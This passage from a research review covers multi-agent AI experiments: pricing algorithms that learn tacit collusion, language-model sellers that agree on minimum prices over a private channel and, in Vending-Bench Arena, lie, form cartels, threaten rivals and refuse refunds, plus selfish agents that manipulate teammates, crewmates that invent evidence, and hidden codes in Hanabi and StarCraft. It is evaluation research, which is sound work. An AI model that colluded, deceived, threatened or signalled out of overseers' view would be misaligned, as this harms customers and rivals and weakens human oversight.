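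The counterexample is sound, and it shows why a researcher should force a price cut on each seller in turn, but it probably doesn't explain the original result. For every session, Calvano and colleagues also calculated the most that each seller could have earned against its rival's final strategy. On average the sellers fell short of this by only 0.2%, whereas B could raise its profit by 9% in the counterexample. If pairs like A and B had been common, the average shortfall would have been much larger. Den Boer and colleagues reply that a small shortfall shows only that the sellers are close to an equilibrium (a state in which neither can gain by changing its strategy), not that the equilibrium is collusive. But when prices are well above the competitive level and neither seller can gain by undercutting, something must be deterring price cuts, and forcing one shows what it is.

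The objection is stronger in the two-price market. Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations there and classified the strategies at the end. In 41%, both sellers had learned to charge the high price if their previous prices matched and the low price otherwise. In another 2.4%, they had learned the other collusive equilibrium, in which both charge the high price until one cuts its price, and the low price from then on. In about 53%, the sellers had not reached an equilibrium. Yet both charged the high price about 75% of the time, so in many cases no working punishment sustained the high price. A researcher who looked only at prices would have greatly overestimated the rate of collusion.

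Epivent and Lambin found that the sellers in the original experiment punish price rises as well as price cuts. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accept this finding in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), a reply to critics, and call it puzzling, though they point out that some textbook collusive strategies also punish any departure from the agreed price. But a rival that raises its price poses no threat, so the sellers seem to have learned to react to price changes in general, without anything like an economist's understanding of why punishment works.

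### Sensitivity to exploration

How a seller explores can determine whether it colludes, competes or gets stuck. In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues varied β, which controls how quickly sellers stop choosing prices at random. About 55% of simulations ended in a collusive equilibrium when β was 0.000001, compared with 46% at 0.0001, 16% at 0.001 and 1% at 0.01. With a higher β, sellers stop exploring sooner and have less time to find the collusive strategy.

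Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found a different effect in 2022. Their Q-learning sellers settled on high prices even when they had no memory or were set to maximise only current profit. The sellers made no random choices and started with unrealistically high profit estimates for every price, a method called optimistic initialisation. Whenever a seller tried a price, it earned less than estimated, lowered its estimate and moved on to another price. This continued until the estimates matched the profits the sellers were earning, which could happen while prices were still high.

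In their reply, Calvano and colleagues compared the two ways of exploring in one market. The products were identical, each unit cost 1, and customers would pay up to 2. Memoryless sellers that explored at random almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Those with optimistic starting estimates settled on much higher prices. When the researchers forced a price cut, sellers that had memory, cared about the future and explored at random punished it, but the optimistic sellers did not.

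This comparison is the best evidence that the forced-deviation test works, because it includes sellers that could not have been colluding but still charged high prices. The test distinguished them from colluding sellers.

Updating one entry at a time seems to be part of the cause. Banchio and Mantegazza showed that in a simpler two-action game, the estimate for defecting changes faster than the estimate for cooperating, which can trap the agents on the boundary between the two. Programs that update every entry after each period are less prone to this, but they need some information about the market to work out what the prices they did not choose would have earned.

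### Slow learning and identical sellers

In the middle of the tested range, sellers needed 850,000 periods on average, which would take about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Den Boer and colleagues add that such a distant reward is worthless under the sellers' own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 165 periods contributes less than 0.1% of total discounted profit, and during those periods the sellers choose almost entirely at random.

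This argument is partly about an unrealistic discount factor. A firm that repriced every five minutes and discounted at this rate would ignore anything more than 14 hours ahead. But raising the discount factor does not easily fix this, because in the two-price market the share of collusive equilibria fell to zero as the factor approached 1.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated the problem of slow learning. They found that profits began to rise long before learning was complete, and suggested that firms might train their programs in simulation before using them. To test whether such training would carry over to new partners, they paired sellers from different sessions and switched off random exploration. The index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The sellers had mostly learned an arrangement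 with a particular partner. Frick reported in work from 2022 and 2023 that actor-critic programs, which learn a policy directly alongside their estimates of value, can learn to collude much sooner than Q-learning does.

The last objection is that the sellers are too alike, because they use the same algorithm, start at the same moment and share the same settings and menu of prices. In the version of *Artificial Collusion* that *Management Science* accepted, den Boer and colleagues argue that competing firms would probably need an explicit agreement to arrange this. They also found that Q-learning does worse than the first alternative pricing rule they tried, so a firm would have reason to abandon it. They conclude that regulators do not yet have grounds to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms that learn by themselves.

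This limitation is serious for real markets, but it matters less in multi-agent experiments, where the agents are usually copies of one program with the same settings and starting time. These are the conditions in which Calvano and colleagues found collusion.

### Sellers that are language models

All the results described so far come from sellers that started with no information about prices and learned their strategies during the experiment. Most work on language-model sellers tests models that have already been trained. Their training data includes text about price wars and cartels, so they can begin to coordinate within a few rounds.

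In an early study of this kind, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high prices went. The researchers traced part of this to the models setting prices to avoid starting a price war.

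*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, all with the same wholesale cost and each trying to maximise its own profit. In one version the agents had a private message channel and used it to collude. In the first round, one wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate. By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

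When Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents interacted through a public board meant to display prices, and matched one another's prices to the penny.

The version with the private channel provides stronger evidence of collusion, because the messages record an agreement that would otherwise have to be inferred from prices. Without the channel, matching prices are ambiguous, since full competition would also push sellers with identical costs towards the same price, close to cost. Anthropic describes the behaviour as collusion but published no price levels, profits or number of runs for this game, and reported no test in which a seller was forced to cut its price.

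The agents' similarity is another possible explanation. Anthropic found that agents built on the same model often make the same choice independently. In a software project, 18 of 30 agents gave their first code branch the same name. Several sellers built on one model might likewise set the same price without responding to one another. This tendency can also work against cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do so, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, even though they could communicate. To tell whether sellers share a habit or are responding to one another, an experimenter could force one seller to change its price and see whether the others follow, or replace one seller with a different model.

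### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena is a simulation in which several language models run competing vending-machine businesses, each trying to make as much money as it can. It tests trained models, but Anthropic also used it to study how training affects them. Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that Anthropic's Claude models lied to others, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds.

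Anthropic attributed this behaviour to two kinds of training, one specific to running a business and one meant to make the models resistant to hostile agents. When the company left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Because Anthropic changed the training, this is stronger evidence about the cause than a test of a single finished model. Anderson describes the two kinds of training together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

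The training against hostile agents had a reasonable purpose, because a model that buys and sells on someone's behalf should not be easy to cheat. But a model that learns to protect its interests against other agents may also learn to threaten them, or to join them in exploiting somebody else. A test with one agent and no rivals could not have revealed the cartels. Anderson notes that, apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, Vending-Bench Arena is the only multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards, the reports they publish on how they tested new models.

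## Learned messages that did not mean what the experimenters thought

The pricing programs could influence each other only through their prices. In other experiments, researchers give agents a message channel to see what code they invent. These researchers expect communication and have a complete record of it, unlike OpenAI in 2026, whose agents left one another notes without any planned channel. Researchers can still misread that record. In one experiment, the messages closely matched the sender's next action, but the receivers ignored them. In another, the receivers relied on the messages, but the symbols did not stand for the objects in the pictures.

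### Inventing a code

Emergent communication is the study of agents that learn their own signals. The signals mean nothing at first, and training reinforces any use of them that earns reward.

The simplest case is a referential game. A sender and a receiver see the same two photographs, say a beaver and a bayonet, and only the sender knows which is the target. The sender picks one symbol from a fixed vocabulary, such as symbol 17 out of 100. The receiver, which sees the photographs in random order, gets the symbol and chooses a photograph. Both agents earn 1 point if the choice is right. At first the receiver is right half the time. If the sender happens to send symbol 17 for the beaver and the receiver chooses the beaver, training makes both agents more likely to repeat what they did.

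A high score in this game shows that the messages carry information about the target, because the receiver has no other way to identify it. But symbol 17 could still mean "beaver", "animal" or "the darker picture". In games where agents also move or trade, they might achieve a high score without using the messages at all.

### Signalling and listening

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) divide communication into two parts. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that at least one message would make the receiver behave differently than it would with no message. Most measures they found in earlier research covered only signalling.

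One of these is speaker consistency, the mutual information between a sender's message m and its own next action a:

Σ p(a, m) · ln[p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))], summed over all actions and messages.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if the two are unrelated.

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. It uses the same expression, but a is now the receiver's action, and the experimenter calculates the probabilities within a single game by trying every message in turn:

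p(a, m) = π_S(m | o_S) · π_R(a | o_R, m)

Here π_S and π_R are the policies of the sender and receiver, and o_S and o_R are their observations. The result is averaged over many games.

Suppose a sender goes left or right with equal probability, and always sends A before going left and B before going right. The table compares two possible receivers.

| | After message A | After message B |
|---|---|---|
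| Sender goes left | 100% | 0% |
| Receiver 1 goes left | 70% | 70% |
| Receiver 2 goes left | 100% | 0% |

The sender's two possible combinations, A with left and B with right, each have probability 0.5. Speaker consistency is therefore 2 × 0.5 × ln[0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = ln 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible value with two actions. For receiver 1, the probability of A and left together is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which equals p(left) × p(A). The same holds for the other three combinations, so every logarithm is ln 1 and causal influence is zero. For receiver 2, causal influence is 0.69, even though the sender's messages are identical in both cases.

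The formula gives zero if the sender would only ever send one message in a given game, even if the receiver's actions depend on which message it gets. Giving every possible message equal weight avoids this problem.

### Messages that receivers ignored

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on small games in which each agent's reward depended on both agents' actions. Each round, both agents saw the full table of payoffs, exchanged messages without a reward penalty, and then acted at the same time. When the payoffs stayed the same throughout training, the agents did not learn to communicate. When the researchers drew new payoffs every round, the messages began to predict the sender's next action. Speaker consistency, a measure of this relationship, was about 0.19 with two actions and four messages, compared with 0.001 for random messages. Plots of the policies also showed one agent clearly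 signalling its intended move.

The researchers then changed the messages and found that in most games the receiver's action stayed the same. The minimum on their published scale for causal influence is the logarithm of the number of messages, not zero, so a receiver that ignores all four messages scores 1.386. The average score was 1.408, and 89% of games were within 2% of the minimum. In the largest games, with eight actions and ten messages, 99.9% were within 2% of their minimum.

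They also retrained the agents with every message scrambled, so that the receiver got a random symbol unrelated to the one sent. No message could now influence anything, yet speaker consistency hardly changed:

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
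| Separate network for messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Rewards barely changed either. With two actions, agents averaged 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

The last two rows explain the pattern. Each agent used one neural network to choose both its action and its message. To choose actions well, the network learned to group situations by the best action. The message output used the same grouping, so messages correlated with actions even when nothing had trained them to. Giving messages their own network removed most of the correlation.

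The receivers had little reason to listen, because both agents could see the payoffs. The researchers trained a separate program to predict an agent's action, and it was about as accurate without that agent's message as with it. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) describes a similar result with evolved robots searching for food. Robots that could not sense the food's direction developed a useful signal in two out of three runs. When the researchers gave them a compass pointing to the food, the signal disappeared.

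### A code that worked on random noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied a referential game in which receivers clearly used the messages. They rebuilt a 2017 game by Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, using photographs of 463 kinds of object. The agents received each photograph as 4,096 numbers from an existing image-recognition network.

In one version, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, they saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so the sender might see one beaver and the receiver another. The 2017 team had introduced the second version to encourage symbols for whole categories. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained 100 pairs of agents on each version. With the same photographs, 96 pairs learned to communicate, but with different photographs only 19 did.

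The researchers compared the agents' internal representations of the images. In successful pairs trained on the same photographs, the two agents represented nearly the same images as alike (a correlation of 0.98), but these similarities had a correlation of only 0.33 with those in the original image data. For example, the similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 in the original data to −0.27 in the sender's representation, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

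The researchers then tested the best pair from each version on new inputs, including random numbers in place of image data. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Noise contains no objects, such as beavers or bayonets, so the agents must have been using some other property of the inputs. When the researchers kept the same pair of noise inputs but switched which one was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. This suggests that the symbols described a difference between the two inputs, such as which had more of some low-level feature, rather than what either one was.

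The scores do not justify Bouchacourt and Baroni's conclusion that the agents had not extracted any concept-level information. The agents scored 72% and 83% when they saw different photographs of the same kind of object, so they must have used something those photographs share. The noise test shows that the code can work without recognisable objects, but the agents may still have used objects when the pictures contained them.

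*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) uses a harder game, in which the sender sees only the target and the receiver has to find it among 128 images. This removes the shortcut of comparing two images, but agents could still succeed by sending a kind of fingerprint computed from the pixels.

### What a message log can show

A message log shows which symbols agents used, how often, and when a pattern first appeared. Combined with a record of observations and actions, it can establish positive signalling, meaning that an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does. Whether the receiver is listening can't be established this way, because the log doesn't show how the receiver would have responded to different messages.

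Comparing messages with the receiver's actions doesn't fully establish whether the receiver uses the messages. If both agents can see that going left earns a high reward, the sender may signal "left" and the receiver may go left without reading the message. The comparison can also miss real communication. Lowe and colleagues describe a receiver that always reads the message and makes the best reply, but the best reply is left in half the games and right in the other half. Averaged over all games, its actions appear unrelated to the messages.

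Some signals never appear in a message log. Grupen's pursuers exchanged information through their positions, so there was no message to replace. In other games, Grupen trained agents to predict understandable facts, such as a teammate's orientation, before choosing an action, and then overwrote those predictions. This lowered the performance of coordinating agents, which distinguished them from agents acting independently.

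Even when a receiver listens to a message, its content may be false. Blumenkamp and Prorok, in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team to cover a grid together, then replaced one member with an agent rewarded only for its own coverage. This selfish agent averaged 103.7 points when it could send messages and 45.5 when it could not. Its teammates averaged 45.6 and 58.6, respectively. The selfish agent had learned to manipulate them using the team's own communication code. When the team resumed learning, the teammates recovered to 60.8 and the selfish agent fell to 32.9.

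### Changing the message

Experimenters can settle most of these questions by intervening, while keeping everything else the receiver observes the same:

- Silencing a message tests whether its presence matters.
- Shuffling, which delivers a message from another episode, tests whether the content matters.
- Replacing a message with one of known meaning tests whether the receiver responds as that meaning predicts.
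- Unfamiliar inputs, such as noise, test which features the code depends on.

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers sent hand-written messages to agents trained to hunt prey. A message that the prey was to the north made the agents more likely to go north. The effect of "west" was less clear, because the agents already tended to go west without any message.

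*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) combines several tests on language models that exchange internal numbers instead of text. In one task, the receiver answered 8.6% of questions correctly without a message, 72.9% with the right message, and 9.3% with a message meant for another question. When the researchers changed the fact given to the sender, the receiver's answer changed to match in 72.9% of cases.

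### Whether the tests create the result

One objection to testing communication by changing messages is that a changed message puts the receiver in a situation it never met in training, and neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs for reasons unrelated to content. A receiver that has always had some message may perform badly when the channel is switched off, even if the messages never carried useful information. Lowe and colleagues make this point themselves and warn against judging communication by switching off the channel after training.

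They recommend training one set of agents with the channel and another without it from the start, so that neither faces a sudden change. Scrambling messages throughout training also avoids a sudden change. If the agents are already trained, an experimenter can replace a message with another that the sender really produces. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) takes replacements of similar length from other questions in the same test. Each replacement has a familiar form, but it may still be unusual to see it paired with the current question.

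Unfamiliarity can explain why a receiver gets worse when given a new message, but it doesn't explain well why a receiver would switch to the specific answer that message implies. It also doesn't explain why Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents succeeded when their inputs were noise.

### Measurement in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still often report measures that describe only the messages. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) lists vocabulary use, message entropy (how varied the messages are), novelty, and whether similar inputs produce similar messages. None of these requires the receiver to use the messages. The paper also lists game accuracy, which does depend on the receiver in a referential game.

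Intervention tests have become more precise. Zhang and Emu found that adding messages between two copies of a small language model lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems by only 1.0 percentage point. A message from another problem lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and giving the message the right content raised it again by 5.2. Comparing accuracy only with and without messages would have wrongly suggested that they hardly affected the model. With a larger model, both effects appeared to reverse.

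A receiver can also respond to a message without sharing a code with the sender. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models exchange lists of ten numbers before playing games such as Stag Hunt. Numbers from an external random generator had no significant association with the receiver's choice in any of 53 tests. Numbers that a model chose as a message had a significant association in 21 of 60 tests, about as often as numbers that a model produced when told simply to output a random sequence (23 of 57).

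In Stag Hunt, where hunting stag together earns 4, one agent often repeated the number 4 while its partner repeated 3. The agent that sent the 4s hunted stag in nine of the 18 games with this exchange, so the 4s were not a reliable promise to hunt stag, though a reader might take them as one.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) distinguishes three ways communication can fail: the message format discards information, the sender leaves it out, or the receiver fails to use it. For example, suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each reports only the probability of a match, both correctly report 50%, and their messages don't help determine whether the right connector arrived. To detect a receiver's failure to use information, Chu and Shen give a model all the information directly and check whether it can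 reach the right answer.

### Language models trained together

Most of these tests use models that have finished training. When language models train together, their messages start out in English but can change meaning as training continues.

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play a version of *Among Us* in which four crewmates try to identify an impostor. During training, the researchers measured each message's effect on listeners and used it as the speaker's reward. After each message, they added up the probabilities that the living crewmates assigned to the true impostor. The reward was the change in this total, so raising it from 0.9 to 1.3 earned 0.4.

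When all the crewmates learned at the same time, they sometimes produced only blank lines on their turns. The impostor was then the only one who spoke, and everyone voted it out. Crewmates won nearly every game in the first round of self-play. Silence had become the signal that identified a crewmate, although someone reading the log could have concluded that communication had collapsed. Replacing one blank turn with an ordinary sentence would probably have exposed the convention, because the others should then have voted against that crewmate. Sarkar and colleagues prevented the convention by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so that it could not join in. They also had to penalise the models for drifting too far from their original language, because discussions turned into random text when the penalty was too weak.

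The reverse can also happen, when a transcript is full of conversation but one agent contributes little. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied an existing method for training a planner and a reasoner to solve mathematics problems together. After training, the reasoner often just summarised or copied the planner. The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's message and checking how much the next message changed. The reasoner's influence had fallen well below the planner's, although both had contributed substantially before training. Accuracy on a 500-problem test fell only from 75.0% to 74.4%, a drop of three problems that would be easy to dismiss as chance.

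The training formula was partly responsible because it divided the learning signal by the number of turns. Each turn of a two-turn solution therefore counted twice as much as each turn of an equally successful four-turn solution. This favoured short exchanges, in which one agent did most of the work. Accuracy rose to 78.4% after Zhang and colleagues removed the division, rewarded messages for their influence on later steps, and let the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again.

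Rewarding agents for influencing each other can make them communicate, but it also makes influence a less independent measure of how well they communicate. The *Among Us* crewmates sometimes invented evidence because it persuaded the others to vote out the right player. These messages influenced the listeners, and experimenters could tell they were false only by comparing them with what the speaker had seen.

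## Hanabi and StarCraft: team scores that hid how the teams played

The card game Hanabi and StarCraft battles are popular tests for teams of cooperating agents, which earn one shared score. In Hanabi, agents came close to the maximum score by using private codes that agents from other training runs did not understand. In StarCraft, teams could win on several maps with almost no information about their teammates or the enemy. The scores were accurate, but they did not support the conclusion researchers often drew from them, that the agents were good at coordinating.

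### How Hanabi encourages private codes

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. The players build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they place, up to 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- give a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one rank in another player's hand and uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens;
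- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card doesn't fit on a stack.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019). They calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify the colour and rank of every card the players need. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a partner points out your only red card, you can guess that they want you to play it. People work this out by asking why the partner chose that hint. Agents trained in self-play can use arbitrary signals, as long as both copies interpret them the same way.

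*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent that averaged 24.17 points in two-player Hanabi. Its developers read through records of its games and noticed that a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant "play your newest card". They then counted, and found that the partner's next action after such a hint was to play its newest card over 80% of the time. About 40% of what the agents knew about their own hands came from conventions like this one, and the rest came from the literal content of hints and from counting cards.

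Agents from other training runs can learn other codes. Bard and colleagues compared agents with similar scores and found that one used colour hints to mean that the partner could probably discard its fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card the partner should play.

### Cross-play

In cross-play, researchers train the same method several times from different random starting points, pair each resulting agent with every other, and put the average scores in a matrix. The numbers in this small matrix are made up to show the typical pattern, but their averages match a real result.

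| First player | With agent A | With agent B | With agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 24.0 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.2 |
| Agent C | 5.0 | 2.8 | 24.0 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and everything else is cross-play. If there are S agents and J(i, j) is the average score when agent i plays first and agent j second, then

self-play = (1/S) · Σ J(i, i)

cross-play = [1/(S(S − 1))] · Σ J(i, j), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j.

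In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading learning method for Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play, with the partners they had trained with, and 2.52 in cross-play, with partners from separate training runs. The researchers trained 12 agents for each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds, and ran 10,000 games for every pairing.

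| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods are practically equal in self-play, where their scores differ by at most 0.16 points, but their cross-play scores differ by almost 20. Hu and colleagues let a team keep its points after losing its last life. Under the published rules such a team scores zero, so applying those rules could only lower the cross-play scores.

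Some of the failures came from particular codes. One SAD agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its worst partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Each interpretation was correct in that agent's own training run.

### Training against private codes

Other-Play, the method in the second row of the table, changes self-play so that arbitrary codes stop working. Hu and colleagues explain it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents learn to choose one of the nine and score 1 point every time with their training partner. But an agent from another run has probably settled on a different lever, so two such agents match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the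 better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out.

Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ,

where a relabelling swaps things that make no difference to the game. In Hanabi these are the five colours, which can be rearranged in 120 ways. In each training game, the agents see the colours under different random relabellings, so one agent's red may be the other's green. A code in which red has a special meaning no longer earns anything, whereas a hint about rank still works.

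Other-Play does not rule out every private code. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours leaves that rule intact, because the rule treats all colours alike. The designers also have to know which features of a game are interchangeable, which is easy for card colours but may be hard elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. People averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the best Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with a self-play agent from earlier work. The sample is small, but the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on only three.

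The self-play agent in this experiment had passed a weak cross-play test, scoring 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, compared with 23.99 with itself. Agents with the same network and settings can develop compatible codes that people don't understand, so a good cross-play score is most convincing when the partners differ in more than their seed.

### Human partners in Overcooked

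*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar weakness in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, earning 20 points per soup. Both can see the whole kitchen, so neither has to pass on hidden information.

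The researchers trained some agents in self-play and others with a model of human play built from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a second human model reserved for testing. In a study with 60 people, the agents trained with a human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agents, though the difference was smaller than in simulation, possibly because people adapted to their partner.

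The recordings show that in a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. When its human partner started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

Self-play had already produced agents that beat expert humans at Go and other competitive games, which may have made it look like a general solution. Carroll and colleagues point out that an opponent's mistake can only help an agent in a two-player contest, but a partner's mistake can hurt the team. In their example, an agent chooses a move that yields 8 if its partner responds perfectly, and gets 1 when the partner does not.

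Agents can score poorly with a new partner even when their codes don't clash. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob could always guess the animal from that number, so the two don't need to agree on anything in advance. Self-play agents still fail with new partners, because Bob has learned only about the bulbs that the Alice he trained with used to light.

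To test how much of the Overcooked problem came from unfamiliar situations, Gessler and colleagues trained agents in self-play from unusual starting positions, collected by letting different agents play together. In the hardest kitchen for standard agents, cross-play scores rose from 59 to 140 points, while self-play scores rose from 163 to 184. The researchers conclude that agents fail mostly because they meet unfamiliar situations. Results from another kitchen support this, since the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank from 61 points to 8. Results from the ring-shaped kitchen support it less well, since the gap shrank only from 118 points to 71.

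### StarCraft teams that barely looked

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced SMAC, a set of 14 battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier or vehicle, sees only part of the battlefield and cannot send messages to its teammates. The team fights an army controlled by the game's built-in program. According to its designers, SMAC requires "learning rich cooperative behaviours under partial observability". It became perhaps the most popular benchmark for cooperative agents, and by 2022 the best methods won nearly every battle on most maps.

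In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested the designers' assumption that SMAC requires agents to react to one another. They trained teams in which each agent received its own identity number and the current time step, but no information about its teammates or the enemy. If the assumption was correct, these teams should have lost.

On four maps, the blinded teams won as often as teams with full observations. The researchers trained teams with MAPPO and tried a second method, QMIX, only on maps that the blinded MAPPO teams had not completely solved. They plotted the win rates as curves without listing exact percentages, but the curves are clear enough to group the maps.

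| Blinded teams | Maps |
|---|---|
| Win as often as teams with full observations | bane_vs_bane, 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z |
| Win often, but clearly less than teams with full observations | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| Do well with QMIX but learn nothing with MAPPO | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Learn no good policy with either method | corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z |

The map names describe the armies. In 3s5z, each side has three Stalkers and five Zealots, and in 27m_vs_30m, 27 Marines face 30.

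The blinded teams could win because every battle on a map began with the same units in the same places. Suppose the starting state is always s₀ and the next state depends only on the current state and the actions a of the whole team. Then

s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), and so on.

On many StarCraft maps, the effects of the team's actions were predictable enough, though not perfectly so, for the agents to memorise a good sequence, such as "move left for three steps, then shoot enemy 2", and replay it in every battle.

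Such a team may look well coordinated, with several agents concentrating their fire on one enemy after another, a standard expert tactic. But they learned this sequence during training, and no agent has to notice what the others are doing during the battle. If one agent did something different, the rest would continue with the same actions.

Each agent still received a list of its available actions, however, and an attack appeared on the list only when the enemy was in range. An agent could therefore learn something about enemy positions from the list. This weakens the claim that the clock alone was enough. The criticism of the benchmark still holds, because the list contains nothing about where teammates are or what they plan.

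In a second test, Ellis and colleagues took teams with full observations and trained another network to predict the teams' estimates of future reward, with every observation hidden from it. For most of the battle, its predictions were off by only 5% to 10% of the average estimate.

### What SMACv2 changed

In SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues drew each team's units at random and varied the starting positions, so an agent's unit type and starting position were no longer fixed. Sometimes the two armies mirror each other across the map, and sometimes the enemy surrounds the agents from four directions. They also gave most units their true sight and attack ranges, which SMAC had made the same for all units.

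Blinded teams did not learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map, even those where ordinary teams often won. Hiding the observations also raised the error in the prediction test by at least 12% of the average estimate on every SMACv2 map tested, compared with at most 7% on any original map.

Random starting positions force agents to look at the battlefield but may not force them to rely on one another. An agent might do well by attacking the closest enemy. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it, and the others may have to infer its position from what that agent does. This version also removes the list of available actions. Teams came close to solving some of these battles when every agent could see every enemy in range, but struggled to reach modest win rates when only the first agent to spot an enemy could see it.

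### What each check can find

Cross-play shows whether an agent depends on the habits of the agents it trained with. It does this by changing the agent's partner, much as the message-replacement tests in emergent communication change a message. A blinded agent shows whether a task can be solved without information that the experimenters thought was essential.

A blinded baseline would not have exposed the private codes in Hanabi. The deck is shuffled, so an agent that ignored its observations would play badly, and the test would correctly show that the agents need their observations. Cross-play would probably have revealed a problem in StarCraft, since two agents with different scripts could interfere with each other. But the cause would not have been clear from the low score, and agents from separate runs that had learned the same script would have passed.

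Bard and colleagues observed something similar in Hanabi, where separate runs of a learning method called Rainbow converged on nearly identical strategies, mostly using rank hints to mean that the newest card was playable. Pairing these runs with one another would therefore be a poor test of how well they play with anyone else.

Blinding takes fairly little compute, since it needs only an ordinary training run with fewer inputs. Cross-play needs several complete runs. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 176 agents on Yokai, a cooperative game that other researchers had proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Each run took up to nine hours on a graphics processor, so all 176 took up to 1,584 hours.

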